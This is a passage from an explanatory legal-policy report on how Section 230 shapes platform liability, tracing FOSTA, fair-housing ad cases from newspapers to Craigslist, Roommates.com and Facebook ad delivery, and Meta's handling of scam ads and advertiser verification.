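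The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed FOSTA's results in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). Prosecutors had brought one case under the aggravated offense, against the owner of cityxguide.com in June 2020, and had not sought restitution for victims. One person had sued under the new provision, asking for $26 million, and a court had dismissed the case. Officials told the GAO that the law was new and that they had succeeded with other statutes. Most of the at least eleven criminal cases against such sites from 2014 through 2020 relied on racketeering and money-laundering charges, and Section 230 had never blocked federal charges of that kind. Federal authorities had seized Backpage on April 6, 2018, five days before FOSTA became law.

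The GAO studied only the new crime and the damages attached to it, not the victims' suits that the change to Section 230 allowed. Its report therefore does not show whether the exception worked. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be too early, after three years, to call the law of little use, but agreed that it had not led to a wave of prosecutions.

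After April 2018 many sites moved their servers and registrations abroad, mostly to Europe. Buyers and sellers scattered to smaller advertising sites, review boards, "sugar dating" services and ordinary social media. This made investigations harder, because Backpage had usually answered legal requests for information, while evidence from a foreign company could take months or years to obtain. An FBI document from 2019 reported a significant drop in the bureau's ability to find victims and traffickers after the Backpage seizure. The GAO could not separate the effects of the seizure from those of FOSTA because the two came within a week of each other.

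The effect on lawful speech is easier to trace. Within days of the Senate's vote in March 2018, Craigslist closed its entire personals section, where most people were looking for dates, saying it could not risk its other services. It had closed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, without any change in the law, and much of that business had moved to Backpage. Sex workers' advocates had predicted that the 2018 law would miss traffickers and chill legal speech, and Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate by new GAO report* (2021) describes them rallying behind the GAO's findings. The findings on prosecutions support the first prediction, but the GAO did not measure the law's effect on speech.

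Liability changed what companies did under both copyright law and FOSTA, but only copyright law gave them a standard they could apply to one item at a time. A host that receives a copyright notice knows which file to remove and that removing it will protect it from liability. FOSTA offered no such procedure, and companies could not be sure which personal ads might count as facilitating prostitution. Cautious companies dropped the whole category, and those that intended to break the law could move abroad. In 2023 an appeals court read the crime FOSTA created narrowly, as covering people who aid and abet prostitution, but Craigslist did not bring its personals back.

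Section 230 has no exception for defamation. A notice-and-takedown rule like the one for copyright would probably have worked for Zeran, because he could identify the ads and AOL could have confirmed with a short phone call that he was not selling T-shirts. But Stratton Oakmont could have sent Prodigy the same kind of notice. Prodigy could not judge whether a brokerage was honest, and facing a $200 million claim, it would almost certainly have deleted the messages. Securities regulators expelled the firm from the industry in 1996, and its president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

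## Discriminatory housing ads in newspapers, on Craigslist and on Facebook

Housing ads show the effect of Section 230 more clearly than libel or fraud does. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids the same discriminatory ads in newspapers and on websites, and nobody has to investigate whether an ad is true. But the newspaper and the website differ in their liability for carrying it.

### The "white home" ad

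The act makes it unlawful to "make, print, or publish" an ad for the sale or rental of a dwelling that indicates a preference based on race, color, religion or national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, and in 1988 it added disability and familial status, which mostly means having children under 18 at home. Courts ask what an ordinary reader would take from the ad, whatever the advertiser intended, so "mature persons preferred" can break the law as surely as "no kids." Owners who live in a building with no more than four units are exempt from most of the act, including its ban on refusing tenants, but not from the ban on discriminatory ads. (An older civil rights law forbids even them to refuse tenants because of race.)

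In January 1970 the *Courier*, a weekly paper in Prince George's County, Maryland, ran a classified ad for a furnished apartment in a "white home." The Justice Department wrote to the publisher, Bill Hunter, suggesting that he tell his staff to stop accepting such ads. According to the trial court's opinion in *United States v. Hunter*, he returned the letter with a note saying that the phrase should offend nobody and that he had given his employees no new instructions. The department sued over that ad and another in June.

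In *United States v. Hunter*, the Fourth Circuit ruled against Hunter. Sobeloff (1972) found nothing in the Fair Housing Act that exempted newspapers. The 1964 ban on discriminatory job ads named only employers, unions and employment agencies, but the housing law applied to anyone who printed or published an ad. Hunter also argued that losing ads would hurt the rest of his paper. Sobeloff doubted that the paper would lose any revenue, since a landlord could not lawfully run a discriminatory ad anywhere else and could still run an ordinary one.

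Sobeloff also explained why newspapers could be held responsible for these ads even though many states exempted them from false-advertising laws. A publisher cannot tell from an ad whether a pill works, but he can recognize a racial preference as easily as his readers can. The man who placed the ad had said he meant it as a kindness, to save Black people a wasted trip.

The First Amendment gave commercial advertising almost no protection until the Supreme Court changed that in 1976. Governments may still ban ads for illegal transactions.

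Newspapers turned the ruling into instructions for their staff. The Wisconsin Newspaper Association's *Fair Housing Policy & Advisory* provides model wording that tells papers to reject an unlawful ad or remove the offending words, and to refer doubtful cases to a supervisor. Papers are to ignore an advertiser's claim to an exemption, so staff have a simpler rule to apply than a judge does.

Oliveri writes in *Discriminatory Housing Advertisements On-Line* (2010) that discriminatory ads largely disappeared from view after *Hunter*, and that lawsuits over blatant ones nearly stopped. Nobody seems to have counted the ads before and after. The remaining disputes were about subtler ads. In 1991 a federal appeals court let Black home seekers sue the *New York Times* over years of real estate ads in which nearly all the models were white.

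### The same words on Craigslist

In 2006 a group of Chicago civil rights lawyers sued Craigslist over more than 100 housing ads, including one that said "NO MINORITIES." The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled for Craigslist in *Chicago Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Inc. v. Craigslist, Inc* (Easterbrook, 2008). It accepted that courts regularly enforce the ban against newspapers, citing *Hunter*. But Craigslist had not written the ads, so it could be liable only as their publisher, which Section 230 rules out.

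The lawyers objected that Congress had not been thinking about housing ads in 1996. Easterbrook agreed, but said that legislatures write general laws to avoid going through every other statute one at a time. The lawyers also argued that Craigslist had "caused" the ads by providing a place for them. Easterbrook replied that, by that definition, people who save money cause bank robberies. Craigslist did nothing to encourage discriminatory wording, such as charging less for ads that contained it.

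He also doubted that Craigslist could check its ads. Users posted more than 30 million notices of all kinds every month, and fewer than 30 people ran the site. A filter that blocked the word "white" would stop an ad for a brick house with white trim. The lawyers had objected to an ad for mentioning a nearby Catholic church and Buddhist temple, but Craigslist considered this a description of the neighborhood.

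Oliveri, a law professor who used to bring housing cases for the Justice Department, thinks these difficulties are overstated. She proposes that software hold back ads containing words such as "kids" or "Christian" until an employee has read them, and that sites with reasonable screening not be liable for the ads they miss. This would catch blatant ads more reliably than subtle ones, as newspaper clerks did. Craigslist instead relies on its users to flag unlawful posts as "prohibited."

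Easterbrook suggested that the lawyers go after the landlords, but this proved difficult. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a coalition of advocacy groups, tried to file more than 1,000 complaints against people who had posted ads online. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rejected the complaints because they did not identify the advertisers, and it refused to subpoena the websites for the names.

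### Counting the ads

The most direct comparison of newspapers and Craigslist comes from Iowa. For the Iowa Civil Rights Commission's *Ad Review Final Report for the Fair Housing Initiatives Grant FH400G07014* (2008), law students read housing ads in twelve newspapers and on Craigslist's pages for eight cities between April and June 2008. By June 21 they had reviewed 9,646 ads and flagged 76 as possibly discriminatory, 65 of them on Craigslist. After legal research, they judged 40 likely to be unlawful, 34 on Craigslist and six in print. Thirty-six of the 40 involved likely discrimination against families with children, including 25 aimed at students.

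The commission did not publish complete totals for each medium, so nobody can calculate what share of Craigslist's ads were unlawful. In partial counts for four cities, up to mid-May, it recorded 823 newspaper ads and 386 Craigslist ads. Craigslist's large share of the violations may therefore not be simply a result of carrying more ads, but only seven of the 40 violations came from those cities.

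The study also shows that online advertisers were harder to reach. The commission could not contact 13 of the 40 because they had taken down their ads, and Craigslist's forwarding addresses stopped working once the ads were gone. Nearly everyone it did reach fixed or removed the ad without a lawsuit.

Oliveri's own study was larger but covered only Craigslist. In 2009 she read 1,000 ads in each of ten cities, half for ordinary rentals and half for shared housing.

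| Type of ad | Ads read | Flagged as potentially unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rentals | 5,000 | 49 (1.0%) |
| Roommates and shared housing | 5,000 | 489 (9.8%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 538 (5.4%) |

Oliveri herself decided which ads to flag. She included ads in which people only described themselves, such as a "white Christian male" looking for a roommate, and left out doubtful cases.

Of the 49 flagged rental ads, 47 discouraged families with children and two concerned national origin. None expressed a racial or religious preference. Landlords had mostly not gone back to asking for white tenants, even though no one was screening their ads. By 2009 most of them probably knew not to write such a thing, but that does not mean they had stopped discriminating. In a 2000 HUD study that sent matched pairs of testers to rental offices, white testers received better treatment than Black testers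 about 22 percent of the time.

The two court rulings isolate the effect of immunity about as well as real cases can, since a newspaper was liable under the same statute for the kind of ad that Craigslist could carry without liability. The ad counts don't isolate it, because the two had different advertisers. Posting on Craigslist was usually free and attracted people looking for roommates, many of whom would never have paid for a newspaper ad or heard of the Fair Housing Act. Newspapers had also spent more than 35 years teaching their regular advertisers what not to write. Some of the gap in Iowa must come from who was advertising and how many ads they placed, but neither study shows how much.

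### Roommates.com and material contribution

Three weeks after the Craigslist decision, the Ninth Circuit ruled on Roommates.com, a site with about 150,000 active listings that did more than accept ads. Before using it, people had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, choosing from menus the company had written. They also had to say what they would accept in a roommate. The site displayed the answers on profile pages and used them to decide which listings to show or email to each person.

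The court held, by eight votes to three, that Section 230 did not protect any of this because the site had developed the content at least "in part." The word "develop" covers almost anything a website does if read broadly, but adds nothing to "create" if read narrowly. In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, Kozinski (2008) chose a definition between the two, under which a site develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct."

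The material contribution test therefore requires a court to identify what makes the content unlawful and ask whether the site supplied or required it. On Roommates.com, the unlawful part was the stated preferences, and nobody could join without stating them. Kozinski compared the site to a real estate broker who tells customers to say whether they are Jewish or find another broker. The site's search and email systems also failed the test because they used those answers to hide listings. An ordinary search engine passes because its criteria have nothing to do with breaking the law. A site that corrects the spelling in a user's message also passes, but one that deletes the word "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" fails because the deletion makes the message libelous.

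The site kept its protection for one feature, an open "Additional Comments" box, because the company had only invited users to describe themselves there. Some users wrote far worse things in the box than any menu allowed.

The dissenters thought that providing a form with standard answers was not developing them, since each user still chose one. Kozinski agreed that users had created their profiles, but said that a profile could have two authors. His view fits the statute's words "in part" better. But it makes protection depend on whether the conduct is allegedly illegal, so a site can lose its defense and learn only after years of litigation that it broke no law.

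The trial court found that Roommate.com had violated the Fair Housing Act, and the company appealed again. After about nine years of litigation, the appeals court held in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com, LLC* (Kozinski, 2012) that the act does not apply to choosing a roommate. It read "dwelling" to mean a whole home, partly because roommates share bathrooms and kitchens and the Constitution protects close personal relationships. The ruling binds only courts in the western states, but if others followed it, 489 of the 538 ads that Oliveri flagged would be lawful.

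The 2012 decision did not disturb the material contribution test, which courts around the country have adopted.

### Who sees the ad

Anyone who buys a newspaper can see the ads in it. On Facebook, an advertiser chooses which users are eligible to see an ad, and the company's software then shows it to some of them. An ad with no offensive words can still be kept from Black users, who have no way of knowing they missed it.

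At first the main concern about Facebook was that advertisers could choose who saw their housing ads. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, bought a housing ad that excluded users Facebook had classified as having an "affinity" with Black, Hispanic or Asian Americans. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. The company promised changes, but a year later it approved dozens of rental ads that excluded groups such as Black users, Jews and people interested in wheelchair ramps. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, it agreed to stop housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting by age, sex or ZIP code.

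That did not affect how the software selected which users saw each ad. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues at Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and the nonprofit Upturn tested this by buying ads with identical target audiences and varying only the content. Job ads for lumber workers reached an audience that was 72 percent white and 90 percent male. The audience was 85 percent female for supermarket cashier ads and 75 percent Black for taxi job ads. The racial makeup of the audience also varied among housing ads.

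The researchers then made images almost transparent. People saw a blank picture, but software could still read it. Delivery remained skewed, which means Facebook's system was using the image itself to predict who would respond, before any users reacted. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers estimated it from North Carolina voter records and the regions where the ads appeared. This makes their figures for race less certain than those for sex.

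In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested whether the software was simply finding people who were qualified for the job. They compared ads for jobs that needed the same skills, such as delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers were men, and for Instacart, where most were women. Facebook showed the Instacart ad to a larger share of women than the Domino's ad. LinkedIn did not show this skew in the same test.

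The Boston Bar Association's *Fair Housing Enforcement in the Age of Digital Advertising* argues that Facebook should lose its Section 230 protection because of findings like those of the 2019 study, since the platform can produce discriminatory results that the advertiser never intended. Courts have moved in this direction. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived a suit by Rosemarie Vargas, a Hispanic single mother in New York who said that a white friend sitting beside her had found more ads with the same housing search on Facebook. The court applied the *Roommates.com* reasoning to Facebook's targeting tools. A California appeals court ruled similarly that year in a case about insurance ads, and its ruling also covered Facebook's ad-delivery software.

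### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the targeting and delivery of housing ads, and settled on the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act but a trivial sum for the company. It also agreed to drop a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build software that would correct skewed delivery. No court ruled on whether Section 230 applied.

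Once enough people have seen a housing ad, Meta's software, the Variance Reduction System, compares them with everyone eligible to see it. Meta does not ask users their race, so the system estimates it from surnames and locations, and only for groups. If women make up half of the eligible audience but 62 percent of those who have seen the ad, the variance is about 12 points, and the system adjusts Meta's bids for ad space to reduce it. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance for sex within 10 percent on 91.7 percent of covered housing ads, and the variance for estimated race and ethnicity within 10 percent on 81 percent of them. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked the results.

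Imana, Korolova, Heidemann and Zeyu Shen tested the system with real ads and reported in 2025 that it reduced variance but raised what advertisers paid for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. They criticized the settlement for counting how many times an ad appeared instead of how many people saw it, and for letting Meta even out the groups by showing the ad less to everyone. The system met its narrow aim of making audiences more balanced, but it did not necessarily help anyone find an apartment.

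The agreement and the court's supervision of it were due to end on June 27, 2026. After that date the agreement no longer requires Meta to run the system, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. Federal enforcement is also less likely than it was in 2022. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent, one of the two theories in the Justice Department's complaint. Checking whether Meta still corrects its audiences would take another paid experiment, whereas a reader in 1970 could find the *Courier*'s ad by opening the paper.

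## Scam ads on Facebook and Instagram

Meta changed how it delivered housing ads because the Justice Department sued. For most other ads, Meta decides what to forbid and how much effort to put into finding violations. Its advertising standards prohibit fake investments, fake prizes, loan fraud and impersonation, much as a careful newspaper would. In November and December 2025, Reuters published stories based on four years of internal Meta documents, which show in unusual detail how a platform enforces its own ad rules. The Pulitzer Prizes honored Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham for the coverage, and the Pulitzer website reprints the stories.

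### From account to auction

To buy most ads, a person needs only a user account, which takes an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. Often nobody checks whether the name is real. A newspaper is exempt from the federal crime of false advertising as long as it names the advertiser on request, but Meta may not know who the advertiser is.

Meta then reviews the ad. The Consumer Federation of America's *Class Action Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), filed against Meta, describes the process from the company's published policies. Software examines the picture, the text, the intended audience and the linked web page, usually within 24 hours, and human reviewers look at some ads. Meta therefore has a form of clearance, and it can reject any ad or require changes.

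Ads that pass Meta's review compete in an auction each time a space opens in someone's feed. Meta weighs the advertiser's bid, the chance that the person will respond, and the quality of the ad. An ad that Meta's software predicts the person will click can beat one with a higher bid. Because the system learns from clicks, people who click on a scam ad are likely to see more scam ads.

Horwitz tested the process by writing ads that asked whether viewers wanted to earn 10 percent a week, which compounds to more than 14,000 percent a year. He placed them through small agencies that rented out accounts belonging to Meta's large Chinese ad partners. He told the agencies he meant to break the rules, and none objected. Meta's system began approving the ads within 20 minutes, and they reached more than 20,000 users in a week. Meta's AI tool also offered ten new versions, one of which opened with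 "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He turned them down. The partners' accounts were protected because Meta has a person review their suspect ads before removing them. In an early test without that protection, the software immediately shut down his flagged ads.

### The documents and Meta's replies

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and prohibited medical products. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but would not give it. Executives nevertheless used 10.1 percent as the starting point for their targets, aiming to cut the share to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027.

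An internal Meta document from December 2024 estimated that the company's apps showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, or roughly four for each of their approximately 3.5 billion daily users. These ads, which had clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year. Responding to the documents in general, Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that they gave "a selective view." He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58 percent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) put the decline in reports at more than 50 percent over 15 months.

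The fall in reports is weak evidence of progress. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports each week that fraudsters were messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of those reports. They concerned messages, not ads, but people who get no answer when they report a message may not bother to report an ad. The count of removed ads leaves out how many remained and how often people saw them.

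A better measure would be prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules. *Meta has a scam problem*, an analysis in the technology newsletter Platformer, notes that no platform publishes this for scams. Meta does publish it for other material, such as violent and graphic content, which *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates at 0.15 to 0.16 percent of what Facebook users view. For scam ads, the report gives only the number removed in 2025, 159 million, and the share removed before anyone reported them, 92 percent. Meta says fuller data will follow.

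According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95 percent certain of fraud. Below that level, a likely scammer could keep advertising but had to pay more to win auctions, which staff called a "penalty bid." Suppose an advertiser must pay $8 per thousand views for a space he could have won for $5. Users see fewer scams if he drops out, but Meta earns more from his ads if he stays. Stone said the purpose was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that testing showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue overall.

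A high threshold for bans protects honest businesses. If the software's scores are accurate, one in twenty advertisers rated 95 percent likely to be scammers is innocent, as are two in five of those rated 60 percent likely. But besides banning suspected advertisers or charging them more, Meta could have held their ads until they proved who they were. That would have delayed honest businesses by a day or two and stopped many scammers.

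According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting questionable advertisers could not take actions in the first half of that year that would lose Meta more than 0.15 percent of revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Stone said the number came from a revenue projection and was "not a hard limit." The manager in charge had told colleagues, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit also covered revenue lost when the software blocked legitimate ads by mistake, so those errors reduced the number of scams the team could remove.

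Meta did not always close accounts that clearly broke its rules. A small advertiser could promote financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders accumulated more than 500 strikes. Meta's policies also missed many scams. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23 percent broke its policies. The rest, which included fake concert tickets and designer goods at 80 percent off, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter." The FTC's list of seven impossible diet claims was also narrow, but a salesperson could tell what it covered.

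Meta was able to reduce scam ads when it tried. China blocks Facebook but lets its companies advertise abroad, and they spent more than $18 billion on Meta's platforms in 2024. Meta calculated that 19 percent of that money paid for scams and other banned ads. A special team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Then, after what one document calls "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), Meta paused the team's work and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its end but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Other changes in those months may also have affected the share.

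### What Meta stood to lose

In November 2024, staff wrote that ads that "present higher legal risk," such as those impersonating a brand or public figure, earned the company $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. They also wrote that the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone said that was not company policy.

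| Meta's internal estimates | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from the riskiest scam ads | $3.5 billion every six months |
| Expected fines for scam ads | up to $1 billion |
| Cost of verifying every advertiser | about $2 billion |
| Revenue lost by blocking unverified advertisers | up to 4.8% of the total (about $7.9 billion at the 2024 level) |
| Cost if Europe and Britain made Meta liable for users' losses | up to $9.3 billion |

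At $7 billion a year from these ads, Meta would earn back $1 billion in fines in about 52 days. But this comparison overstates what Meta would lose by dropping the ads, because other ads would take their place. If the new advertisers paid 80 cents for every dollar the scammers had paid, Meta would lose $1.4 billion a year, not $7 billion. Fines of $1 billion every year would still cost less than that, and dropping the ads would be cheaper only if the new advertisers paid more than about 86 cents. The $1 billion in the document appears to be a total rather than an annual amount.

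Scams also hurt Meta's business in ways the table omits. Stone argued that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them, and a person who loses savings to a fake ad may trust real ads less. But in 2022, Meta rated scam ads a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on impersonations of celebrities and big brands. Their complaints could reduce engagement and revenue, which gave them more influence over the company than other scam victims had.

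Advertiser verification, an identity check that an advertiser must pass before its ads run, would have been the most direct remedy, and staff knew it. A 2022 analysis found that 70 percent of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products, and staff thought they could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. A company that does such checks for Google quoted at least $20 per advertiser, but Stone said Meta turned the company down because its process was too slow. At $20 per check, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so the estimate presumably covers much more than the vendor's fee.

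Lost revenue was the larger expense. The two expenses together would come to nearly $10 billion in the first year, while fines would be at most a tenth of that. Only the last line of the table comes close to $10 billion. Few governments had yet tried to impose a cost of that size, although Meta gave its handling of scams the highest possible risk score in a 2025 internal ranking of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks.

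### Taiwan's $180,000 fine

After a sharp rise in investment scams, Taiwan passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify financial advertisers. Regulators also wanted Meta to act on reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they extended the verification requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of about $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, published the Reuters account of what followed.

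Before Taiwan required advertisers to be verified, about 18 percent of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke the company's policies on false advertising or banned products. Fines for 1,900 ads would have equaled that revenue. Meta staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the rule would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. A year later, its system would not let Horwitz show his test ads in Taiwan or in Singapore, which also requires verification. Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations. As with broadcast licenses, the threat of penalties had more effect than the penalties themselves.

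Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says that scam ads about investments fell 96 percent and those impersonating people fell 94 percent. It counted these two kinds of scam over about a year, during which it also scanned ads with its own AI system and opened a website for reports from the public. Meta's own tests measured the early effect of identity verification alone, and found that it immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29 percent in the places requiring it. The ministry had a policy to defend, while Meta's staff were writing for colleagues, so 29 percent is the safer guide to what verification does by itself. The ministry's figures may still be a fair guide to its effect when combined with other measures and a large fine.

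Meta also found in its experiments that many of the blocked ads were shown in other countries instead. An advertiser often chooses several countries at once. When the system could not show an unverified ad in Taiwan, it spent the same budget in the remaining countries, and Meta recovered much of the revenue. "This would go for harm as well," a staff member wrote in March 2025. Taiwan's rule protected people there partly at the expense of users in countries without one. Staff concluded that verification would reduce scams, rather than move them to other countries, only if Meta enforced it worldwide.

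In late 2024 they proposed doing so voluntarily, which would let Meta "set our own definitions of verification." They planned to announce it in the first half of 2025, postponed the announcement, and then dropped it. The documents do not give a reason.

### Google's checks and Meta's political ads

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had reached more than 90 percent. For financial ads, it also checks whether a national regulator has authorized the company. Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* reports that this check has blocked or removed 327.8 million unauthorized ads worldwide.

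It is harder to say how much safer this has made Google. Platformer compares the 415 million scam ads that Google removed in 2024 with Meta's 134 million and suspects that Meta underperforms, but a company that removes more ads may receive more. Meta's own staff provide better evidence. In April 2025 they reviewed online forums where fraudsters trade advice and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. Consultants Meta hired to study the Chinese market similarly found that Google required thorough identity checks and that would-be abusers saw Meta's enforcement as inconsistent.

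Meta had already verified political advertisers in the United States. During the 2016 election, Russian buyers posing as American activists had placed ads on Facebook, some of them paying in rubles. From 2018, anyone buying a US political ad had to supply an identity document and confirm a US address, and users could see who was behind the ad. Rob Leathern, who oversaw the program, told Reuters he had expected Meta to extend the checks to other advertisers, but it had not done so by the time he left in 2020.

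Facebook began checking advertisers' identities with political ads, where it had little revenue to lose. Zuckerberg said in 2019 that ads from politicians would bring in less than half a percent of the next year's revenue. The early checks covered the identity of the person buying the ads but not the name on the "paid for by" label. In October 2018, Vice News reporters applied to run ads "paid for by" each of the 100 US senators, and Facebook approved all of them. A broadcaster must use reasonable diligence to find out who the sponsor really is.

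Since then Meta has moved closer to Google on verifying advertisers. In 2024, 55 percent of its ad revenue came from verified sources, and by late 2025 Stone put the figure at 70 percent. In March 2026 the company set a goal of 90 percent by the end of the year, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication. Meta (2026) says the rest will come from low-risk businesses, "like your local ice cream shop." eMarketer's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns* lists what can trigger a check, including where the ads run, past violations and the type of ad.

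A share of revenue is a lenient measure because big brands supply so much of that revenue. Meta could reach 90 percent while leaving many small accounts unchecked. The result would then depend on how well Meta identifies low-risk accounts, and its 2024 documents give little reason for confidence in that.

Verification is, in Stone's words, "not a silver bullet." Newly verified ad agencies in China were selling $240 million of advertising a year, and Meta found that half of it broke the rules. Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, gave a headquarters address that did not exist. Scammers can also use AI to forge documents. Verification works best when someone can use the identity to act against a scammer, but the consultants found that Chinese authorities generally ignored fraud aimed at foreigners.

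### Searching the Ad Library

In 2018 Meta also opened its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms, searchable by keyword. Television and newspapers had nothing like it, so regulators had to record broadcasts or buy the papers. Regulators soon used the Ad Library to check on Meta.

In 2024, fake celebrity endorsements and investment scams were spreading in Japan, and Meta feared the country would pass a verification law. Meta staff worked out which names and keywords people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found. According to one memo, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists." After a few months, staff found no scam ads in these searches for four days in a row. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not pass the law.

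Stone replied that deleting an ad from the library also removes it from Facebook and Instagram, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. The first point is correct, and the people who would have seen those ads were better off. But keyword searches are useful to outsiders as a sample of the rest of the ads. Once Meta removes scams specifically from the results of those searches, outsiders can no longer use them to estimate how common scams are under other keywords.

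Meta made the tactic part of a "general global playbook" for the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Under the playbook, Meta would offer regulators a voluntary program a year before an expected law, ask for time to let it work, and after six months require checks only of "new and risky" advertisers. In October 2025 Meta announced in *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025) that it would begin requiring advertisers who met its risk criteria to verify who benefits from and pays for their ads. Meta said it was following Thai guidelines. Stone denies that the company tries to stall regulation.

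### The lawsuits

Customers who lose money to a scam ad have found it hard to sue Meta. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 bars claims such as negligence, which would hold Meta responsible for other people's ads, but not claims that Meta broke its own promises to users. Much of the litigation since has therefore focused on what Meta promised.

Meta's terms of service state that it will take "appropriate action" if it learns of harmful conduct. In a suit by Facebook users now before the Ninth Circuit, the company argues that this language is a warning that it may remove users' posts, not a promise to take on the "impossible task" of shielding everyone from misleading content (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)).

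Other private plaintiffs have lost. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a case over fraudsters' real estate ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Another federal judge dismissed two class actions by investors who had lost nearly $30 million to stock schemes advertised on Facebook and Instagram. That dismissal rested on federal securities law, which bars state claims of that kind, and not on Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

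Governments and consumer groups began suing Meta after the Reuters stories, starting with the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands in December 2025. The Consumer Federation of America sued in the District of Columbia in April 2026, under a law that lets a nonprofit sue on behalf of consumers. Tech Justice Law's *Consumer Federation of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a page by one of the federation's lawyers, lists claims for misrepresentation, omission and unfair trade practices, and a request for triple damages. Meta has raised Section 230 as a defense, and in July the federation was urging the judge to reject it (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)).

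On May 11 Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, sued on behalf of all Californians under the state's false advertising and unfair competition laws (Reuters, *California county sues Meta over scam ads*, 2026). On October 22 Rhode Island became the first state to sue. It is seeking penalties for each violation, Meta's profits from the ads, refunds for consumers and a court-appointed monitor (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). One ad in its complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. Stone called the suit "unfounded" and said the attorney general had refused to discuss what Meta does against scams (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026).

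These suits make two main arguments. The first is that Meta deceived the public by saying it fought scams aggressively while limiting what its staff could do about them. This argument fits *Calise* well, and the documents help to prove it. But liability would rest more on Meta's statements than on the ads, so a company that loses such a case can comply by promising less. Meta's lawyers already interpret its terms of service as promising less.

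The second argument is that Meta helped to make the ads. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company provided design help, audience selection and targeting that led scammers to vulnerable people. *People of the State of California v. Meta*, the law firm BLB&G's page on the Santa Clara case, says that Meta "contributes materially" to the fraud, which echoes the *Roommates.com* test. Tools that treat every advertiser alike will probably not be enough to support this argument, since the Craigslist court saw no fault in merely providing a place for ads. The AI tool that Horwitz tried is harder for Meta to defend, because it wrote claims about income that he had not made. A federal court in California has taken up that question in *Bouck v. Meta*.

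If either argument succeeds, the penalties could be far larger than Meta forecast in 2024. The day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion after a jury found that the company had misled consumers about the privacy of their data. New Mexico has about two million people, and the amount is 25 times what Meta expected to pay in fines for scam ads.

### Bills to require verification

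The SCAM Act (S. 3774 and H.R. 7548) would require social media platforms to verify advertisers' identities, run systems to detect fraud and impersonation, and review complaints promptly, according to *Congress*, a Resistbot petition supporting the bill. Consumers, states and the FTC could enforce it. The bill has sponsors from both parties and was still pending in Congress in October 2026.

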